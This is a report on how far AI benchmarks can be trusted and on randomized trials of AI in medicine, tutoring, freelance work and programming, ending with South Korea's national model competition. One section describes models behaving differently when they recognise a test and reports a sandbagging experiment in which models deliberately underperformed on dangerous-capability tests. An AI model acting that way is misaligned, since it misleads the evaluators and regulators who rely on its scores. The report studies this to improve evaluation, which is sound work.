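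At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks included material partly because it was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers. National licensing exams may have a similar weakness, because examiners choose questions that separate good human candidates from bad ones, and models make different mistakes from people.

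The review ends with a checklist of eight recommendations. The table applies them to the consumer agency's test of advice on the two-year guarantee.

| Recommendation | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State that the test covers faulty goods but not rent or employment |
| Measure only that ability | Check that models don't lose marks for the format of their answers |
| Use representative tasks | Draw questions from a random sample of real complaints |
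| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Say which questions come from old law exams |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions private and check whether models can recite the others |
| Compare models statistically | Report margins of error |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the law, the dialect or the grading |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why a good score should mean good advice |

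When two experts coded the same 46 papers for the review, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies and governments publish outside the main conferences, including many national ones. More importantly, it did not examine whether benchmarks with more of these faults are worse at predicting performance in use. A paper that reports no margin of error may still rank the models correctly.

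Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) sorts the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. In one example, a model that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting the chest drains that doctors had inserted to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20 per cent.

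Researchers compared existing medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI. Most did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians requested most urgently. A health ministry could avoid this by asking its doctors what they need before it commissions test questions.

Eriksson and colleagues searched specifically for criticism of benchmarks, so their review can't show how common each fault is. They conclude that benchmarks are not yet good enough to be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances policymakers want. This conclusion is a serious problem for proposals to let a single score decide which products may enter a market.

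### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was a carefully checked test that served as a standard measure for about 18 months. Its tasks come from real faults that programmers have fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and must write a repair. It passes if the repaired program satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and kept 500.

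OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The hidden tests often required details that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to write.

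OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that a later version of the software had added. The hidden tests required this setting, but the task description left it out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks.

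The two problems made each other worse. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the name the hidden tests expect, while an equally good model that has never seen the repair fails them.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16 per cent of the full test. If none of them could be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score no more than about 84 per cent. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 1 September 2026. If that run used all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the programmers' repairs, or it may have inferred the likely repairs from the surrounding code. Inferring them would be an impressive skill, but the score doesn't show which it did.

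Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test as flawed, although its earlier estimate of the error rate was only 5-10 per cent. Epoch AI also reports that models scored significantly higher after it upgraded its testing software and token limits in February 2026, so some of the difference between scores from before and after the upgrade does not reflect progress in the models.

The hidden tests could be too lenient as well as too strict. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

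OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the test's 731 public tasks, in which AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

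A test of legal advice can go wrong in the same way. If the rubric gives marks for citing a particular statute but the question doesn't ask for citations, a model can give perfect advice and still lose marks, while a model that has seen the rubric will cite the statute and get those marks.

### Small error rates over repeated use

A score of 98 per cent sounds close to perfect, but people use a public service many times. If a model makes an error with probability e on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error in n attempts is

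1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

The same formula applies to an agent that must complete several steps in a row. An agent that has a 2 per cent error rate per step and cannot correct its mistakes would complete a 20-step task 67 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, it would need an error rate of about 0.26 per cent per step.

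*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The test has 136 groups of four questions (544 in total) that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers, all from Google, ran each of 18 models six times on every question. From these runs they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

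The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent under the stricter consistency rule. The gap was much wider for slightly weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 points on consistency.

The leading models' errors were concentrated on particular questions. If errors were independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only 61 per cent of the time, and the leading models did much better than that. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on single tries and 97.5 per cent when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it failed nearly the same questions each time.

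Troublesome questions are hard to find in advance, because a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its group. Most groups with any failure had just one troublesome question. A chatbot that gives the right advice about a kettle may therefore give the wrong advice about a toaster. Writing three variants of a question takes far less work than writing three new questions, so even a small national test could check for this.

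The 86 per cent figure does not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed at least once. Visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and most of the leading models were considerably more consistent on text alone. The figure also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because the researchers did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question. On a single try at the original questions, individuals working without tools got 90.8 per cent right, which is lower than the best models' scores.

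When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency on mathematics and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but on visual tasks it rose only from 66.8 to 69.9. An office that wants a model to read charts or scanned forms can't expect to fix inconsistent answers by paying for more reasoning.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves differently when tested might recognise a test by its four lettered options, an invented company name or a harmful request much blunter than real ones. This is a particular problem for safety scores, because a model that is more careful during tests will look safer than it is.

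Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10 per cent of risky conversations when nothing suggests it is being tested, and in none when something does. If 80 per cent of an institute's prompts reveal that they are tests, the institute will measure a failure rate of 2 per cent (0.2 × 10 per cent). A rival model that fails 4 per cent of the time under all conditions would look twice as dangerous in the test but would be safer in use. The institute can't correct the scores, because it doesn't know how many of its prompts the model recognised as tests.

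Test scores can also hide dangerous skills. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities. The experiment shows that a developer could hide a capability from a regulator, but not that models do this without instructions.

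Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. This affects knowledge tests less than safety tests, since a model has no obvious reason to change its answer to a factual question. Writing new local questions doesn't solve the problem for safety tests, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen before. It would help more to base the prompts on real conversations and compare the results with those from the usual artificial prompts. If a model refused far more often on the artificial prompts, the institute would have reason to distrust the model's safety score.

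### How much a national test adds to a general one

A government has little reason to pay for a national test if it can predict the results from free public ones. One way to check is to calculate the correlation between models' scores on the national test and their scores on a public one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in one set of scores that the other can explain. If the correlation is 0.9, the public scores explain 81 per cent of the variance in the national scores and leave 19 per cent unexplained.

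The remaining 19 per cent of the variance can still produce large prediction errors. Suppose that scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models. If a ministry predicted the national scores from the general ones, its errors would have a standard deviation of 10 × √0.19, or 4.4 points, and 95 per cent of its predictions would be within about 8.5 points of the actual score. The ministry could safely reject a model that was 30 points behind on the general test, but it couldn't choose between two models that were 3 points apart.

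The correlation will also be lower among the models the ministry is seriously considering, because they are closer in ability. If the shortlisted models' scores on the general test have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the prediction errors are still 4.4 points, the correlation within the shortlist will be about 0.53 rather than 0.9.

Some of the remainder is chance, however, and a small national test may add little else. In this example the unexplained variance is 19 squared points. At 70 per cent accuracy, sampling error could account for up to 17 of these if the test had 125 questions, but only about 4 if it had 500. (The true figures would be lower if all the models answered the same questions, because an unusually hard selection would lower everyone's score.)

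MÖVE's rankings with and without its private datasets had correlations of 0.91 and 0.88, which leave 17 and 23 per cent of the variance in the ranks unexplained. Both rankings included the public datasets, so the correlation between the public and private material alone was probably lower. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which leaves 47 per cent of the variance unexplained.

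*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on two tests of the same capability. Another national test of reasoning would therefore probably rank models much as existing tests do.

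Safety tests were less consistent, and even those meant to measure the same property often correlated only weakly. BBQ-accuracy, a bias test, produced model rankings closer to those of a reasoning test than to those of other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier work that found that many safety tests correlate strongly with general capability. A country that relied on such a test could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

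A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is useful, since a test with a random answer key would correlate with nothing. Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks in non-Latin scripts, so their results are weak evidence about languages such as Hindi or Amharic. GPT-4 and GPT-4o performed very differently in Hausa, which their English scores did not reveal, so generalising from English is risky.

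Correlation also does not reflect how high the scores are. If every model scored 30 points lower on national law than on a general legal test, the correlation would be perfect. The general test would be enough to choose the best model, but only the national test would show that even the best was too poor to use.

A ministry could find out what its test adds to a general score, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, by using that score to predict each model's result. It could then retest the models that did much better or worse than predicted, using new questions. If the differences disappeared, they were probably due to chance.

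### Real progress and useful repairs

Flawed tests have still tracked large improvements. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified was a strong signal of progress after its release but no longer is. The best scores on SWE-bench rose by about 60 points between early 2024 and 2025, while the audit found faults in 16 per cent of the Verified tasks. Memorised answers may explain some of the rise, but they do not explain all the progress in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which a model could not have copied from a leaked exam.

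A flawed test can still show that models have improved greatly in two years. It is much less useful to a ministry choosing between the two best products on the market, whose scores may differ by less than the test's error rate.

There is good evidence that public questions inflate scores, which supports keeping some questions private. Eriksson and colleagues report that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. Private questions can still leak or have wrong answers.

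Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept 432 private. The public questions rank models almost exactly as the full set does, with a correlation of 0.97, but the researchers chose them partly for how well they distinguish between models. A national test could use the same kind of split to detect contamination. If a new model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, and earlier models did not, its developer probably trained it on the public ones.

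Replacing test questions regularly makes old leaks less harmful, and AI can reduce the cost. *BenchBench* (2026) had models write more than 16,000 test questions, and two people checked a sample. Of the 146 questions that both assessed, at least one person found a fatal flaw in five, or 3.4 per cent. But both flagged only one of those five, and three reviewers per task had not been enough to keep flawed tasks out of SWE-bench Verified. New questions may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace. The sponsor should keep some of the old private questions in each edition so that it can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or only from the new questions.

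Audits of individual questions have the most direct evidence behind them, because they find specific, fixable faults. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Audits are also becoming less laborious. On SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, so human engineers didn't have to read the rest. They judged 249 of the flagged tasks to be broken.

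A small agency could have several strong models answer its questions and ask lawyers to review the ones where the models disagree with the answer key. If three lawyers spent ten minutes each on 100 such questions, the work would take 50 hours and cost USD 3,000 at the USD 60 an hour assumed earlier. The lawyers should also check a sample of the questions that the models got right. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that its model often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that accepted bad repairs.

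Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on the questions that passed the audit.

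## Trials and field measurements of AI in real use

Audits and private questions make test scores more trustworthy, but the tests still measure the model without a user. To find out whether an AI system helps people, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. If they assign the system at random, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference in results is probably due to the system.

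### Medical decisions with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared how well three models performed alone with how well members of the public performed when using them. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

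The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group's success rate would be about 47 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43 per cent of all their answers were right, compared with 56.3 per cent for the models alone and 20 per cent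 for blind guessing.

The conversations show where the right answers got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points because the models didn't get the information they needed or misinterpreted it. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were right, so participants were little better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

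Command R+ did worst when tested without users. In conversation, it mentioned a relevant condition most often, though the margins of error overlap, but its users ended up naming the fewest relevant conditions. A ministry that chose among the three models only by their scores without users would have learnt little about which one helped people most.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

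Neither of two cheaper methods would have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but their scores were only weakly related to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded in that scenario. The team then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario did not correlate with the real ones. This casts some doubt on Singapore's legal test, in which a simulated user supplies the missing facts, although simulations may have improved since.

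The trial has limits too. Participants were acting for a payment of GBP 2.25, without a patient's fear or ability to notice a new symptom. The scoring rule accepted an answer if any condition in it was right, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They used the models between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three with far more capable ones.

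No one appears to have published a replication with the frontier models of 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown. The cause probably remains, since the models in Singapore's legal test often failed to ask for missing facts.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities have run larger trials lasting weeks or years. Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations of students' scores, where a gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

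| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students aged 13 or older | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Units randomly assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 year groups | 30 instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison | Normal maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, some with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
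| Outcome | Maths test by an outside firm | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| Use of the tutor | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1 per cent. Teachers in the control classes had the same training, so the training can't explain the gain. But their students had no tablets or computers for these lessons and didn't follow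 the same lesson plan, so the trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, the devices and the lesson plan.

Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because students in those countries typically progress slowly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more, with the effect rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation in their initial score. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, compared with 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above. This difference matters to a ministry deciding whether to buy AI tools to help its weakest students.

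*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students in Tennessee using Khanmigo, an AI tutor in the practice website Khan Academy that coaches students without giving them answers. Students used the website in daily remedial sessions but mostly ignored the tutor. The median student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were similar to those found in other research on Khan Academy without AI. No group used the website without the tutor, so Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out that the tutor contributed something.

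The tutor at the University of Maryland was built on GPT-4o and drew on each course's own materials. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that the tutor lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students in classes with the tutor also participated less in online coursework. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract of the version published in October, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, does not include this weaker estimate.

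The Maryland result is hard to explain as harm from using the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that about 40 per cent of the students who tried it did so only once. If the tutor affected only the 15 per cent who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15) to produce the average effect, enough to move an average student almost to the bottom of the class.

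Something else must account for most of the difference. Instructors with the tutor may have changed how they taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is quite possible with only 30 instructors. The instructors also knew whether their class had the tutor, which may have affected the grades, since instructors usually decide them. In Sierra Leone, the firm that scored the tests did not know which students had used Gemini.

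### Setting and manner of use

The three tutors ran on different models, so capability may explain some of the variation in results. A trial that kept the model constant gives better evidence that how a model is used matters. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study by Bastani and colleagues, who gave one group of high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 and another group a version limited to tutoring. Those with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. The tutoring version avoided this harm. Both groups used GPT-4, so its score on a mathematics benchmark could not explain the difference between them.

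The Maryland tutor gave direct answers by default. It also had a tutoring mode, but by the end of term only two instructors had it switched on. Nearly three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work.

Other universities had better results when instructors designed an AI tool for their own course and refined it as students responded. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. The result fits the experience in Sierra Leone, where teachers planned each session with Gemini. The instructors' role also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere, because a university that buys the same model will have different instructors.

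A school can't predict from a capability score whether students will open an AI tutor, whether they will ask it for help or for answers, or whether the teacher will build a lesson around it. But the school can use the score to rule out a tutor that gets the mathematics wrong.

### Hosting a trial without a frontier developer

Schools in Sierra Leone used a product that was already on the market, so the study did not require a model's weights or access to an unreleased version. The country's ethics committee reviewed the plan and the education ministry authorised it. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges the ministry's support in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Oreopoulos and Low cite another evaluation of a maths tutor in eleven Ghanaian schools. In that evaluation, two sessions a week with the tutor, Rori, which runs on WhatsApp, raised growth scores by about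 0.36 standard deviations.

Hosting a trial does not give a country control over it. Google had an interest in a good result, and it wrote the report with its partner. The team reduced the risk of bias by registering its analysis plan in advance and paying an outside firm to write the tests. A ministry could also ask for the data, the right to publish its own analysis, and a third group of classes that used a rival product or ordinary software. The third group would help most in deciding what to buy, because a comparison with normal lessons can't show whether a cheaper product would have done as well.

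Maryland tested its own product, an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked for the trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. The university then published the unflattering result, with the provost as a co-author. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding back the wider launch. Even if the tutor didn't lower anyone's grades, the university learnt that few students wanted to use it.

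### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real jobs without deploying it in a workplace. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of USD 200, with means of 28.9 hours and about USD 630. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

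The best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent, in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For a test of this size, the margin of error on the top score is about 6 points, so the rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance.

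Better test conditions probably account for part of the increase in scores. For the mid-2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. The higher scores are still relevant to buyers, who could make similar arrangements, but they reflect progress in the software around the models as well as in the models themselves.

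Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human grades on earlier models. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human evaluators, and its rate for Opus 4.8 was more than double the human one. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current agents do badly. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help people choose between them, but not decide whether any of them was good enough.

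Mazeika and colleagues report that their human evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of consistent grading, because at a pass rate of 2.5 per cent, chance alone would produce about 95 per cent agreement. At a pass rate of 41 per cent, chance would produce only about 52 per cent, so the same level of agreement would now be good evidence.

The index behind the 41.3 per cent automation rate leaves out work that involves talking to a client and work that takes time to assess, such as improving a website's position in search results, so the rate does not mean that agents can do 41 per cent of remote jobs. Failures also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to USD 150 per project, so at a 15.8 per cent success rate each acceptable result could have cost as much as USD 950, more than the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and a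 41.3 per cent success rate, the maximum would be about USD 360, and the client would still have to check which results were acceptable.

A government could build a similar test from work it has already paid for, such as maps, brochures and statistical reports in its own language. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 work samples for an average of USD 41 each, or about USD 23,000. Reviewing the samples and grading the agents' work would cost more, but the officials who accepted the original work would be well placed to judge whether the agents' work is acceptable.

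### Code that a maintainer would merge

The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026 in a similar attempt to make a software test more like real work. It grades an AI-written change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the shared code). Passing automatic tests is only part of that, because the maintainer also has to read the code and look after it for years. Anthropic reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

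Claude Opus 5 had scored 97 per cent on SWE-bench Verified two months earlier. The two scores suggest a wide gap between code that passes tests and code that people want, but they come from different models and different tasks, and FrontierCode's tasks may be harder. The maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench repairs are more direct evidence of a gap, because the maintainers rejected many of the same repairs that had passed the hidden tests.

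FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to show a trend. The evidence that the gap is closing comes from the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent went from failing almost all projects to completing 40% of them in 13 months. A ministry that based its automation policy on the 2025 result would now be badly wrong.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial with software developers is also dated, because it tested the tools of early 2025. METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time and believed afterwards that it had saved 20 per cent. People who rely on their own impressions of a tool can therefore be wrong about whether it helps them or slows them down.

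In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to save time, about 18 per cent for developers from the original trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. It therefore probably missed many of the tasks for which AI was most useful, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

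Other trials will have this problem too, because once a tool is popular, it is hard to find people willing to go without it, and a control group may use it anyway. Palmer notes that Maryland's students had access to other AI tools throughout the trial. A government has the best chance of getting a clean comparison before it makes a system available to everybody.

### What a trial costs

Paying participants can be the cheapest part of a trial. Paying 1,298 participants GBP 2.25 each cost Bean and colleagues about GBP 2,900, and collecting the answers took eight weeks. Doctors also wrote the scenarios, and the researchers built the chat system and analysed 2,400 responses. School trials also need devices, training and tests. Khan Academy with its AI tutor costs about USD 15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand, but neither figure includes the cost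 of evaluation.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the trial has to detect. If chance assigns each person separately, each group needs about

16 / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an effect of 0.26, each group needs about 240 people. For an effect of 0.07, like the one in Tennessee, it needs about 3,300.

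Trials that assign whole classes need more students, because students in the same class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. The Sierra Leone trial included 1,763 students, but its confidence interval is about as wide as one would expect from 290 students assigned individually. Adding classes would have narrowed the interval much more than adding students to the existing ones. In a trial this imprecise, only a large estimate would be statistically significant, so a significant estimate is likely to overstate the effect. The true gain may therefore be smaller than 0.26.

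Faster trials can lose too many participants. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes short trials of Medly, a revision tool for the GCSE science exams that English students take at about 16. It reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations, but 31 per cent of the students who took the first test missed the final one, and more dropped out of the control group than the group with the tool. If weaker students were more likely to leave one group than the other, the estimate could be too high or too low.

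### How results age

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) appeared online almost 16 months after the last participant had finished. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in less time. Google and Fab AI took only five months to publish their trial with students, but Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after the first six weeks of the trial. They accepted the change because an ordinary classroom would also have used the latest version. The trial is therefore better evidence about a way of teaching with Gemini than about any particular model.

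Findings about people probably last longer than findings about models. Long before chatbots, researchers found that only about 5 per cent of students used educational software as much as its makers recommended, so students' neglect of Khanmigo was not specific to one model. Better design may still change such habits. Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, and after the trial it introduced a version that starts the tutor automatically during practice. The Tennessee results do not show how well that version works.

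### Combining quick tests with slower trials

A state can use cheap tests to decide which systems to trial. Suppose the consumer agency with the kettle question is considering ten chatbots. It could run its own legal questions on all ten within days and reject those that get the law wrong. It could then ask members of the public to resolve realistic complaints using the best two or three, and compare their decisions with those of people using whatever they normally would. It would need about 400 people per group to detect a rise in correct decisions from 45 to 55 per cent. At Bean and colleagues' rate, a trial of one chatbot would cost GBP 1,800 in payments to participants. South Korea used both benchmarks and panels of users in its state competition.

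After that, the agency could introduce the chosen chatbot in a few regions at a time, in random order. The regions still waiting would serve as a control group, and nobody would go without the service permanently. The agency could then measure the outcomes it cares about, such as how many people with a valid claim get their repair.

Usage logs alone wouldn't be enough to establish whether an AI tool helps. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. But the study didn't assign students at random, so the keener ones might have scored higher anyway.

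New versions of the chatbot will come out before the trial ends. The agency could rerun its quick test on each one, read a sample of conversations, and repeat the small user trial if the chatbot began to behave differently. It should also record whether higher scores on the quick test lead to better decisions by users, since Bean and colleagues found almost no such relationship for medical advice. If scores keep rising but users' decisions don't improve, the agency should spend its money on getting the chatbot to ask the right questions and explain its answers, rather than on a more capable model.

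## South Korea's state competition, where the top scorer was eliminated

In August 2026 the South Korean government compared four domestic AI models using benchmarks, a panel of experts and two groups of users. The model with the best benchmark score came last overall, and its developer, the start-up Motif Technologies, lost its place in the national programme. The Ministry of Science and ICT later published each team's scores, so anyone can recalculate the totals and see what decided the result.

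### What the teams compete for

The Independent AI Foundation Model project, or Dokpamo for short in Korean, supports models that Korean companies build themselves. On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Under the original terms, given in the Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the teams would receive processors, data and support for talent, and one team would be eliminated every six months. Two finalists would then spend 2027 developing models with about 95 per cent of the capability of the world's best.

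The main prize is computing power. Each team that survived the second round was to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors, up from 768 in the first half of 2026, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026). Renting them for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, or roughly USD 28 million at 1,450 won to the dollar. The programme's total budget is 530 billion won up to 2027. DigitalToday reports that a team may also use the name "K-AI company", which could help a small firm find customers.

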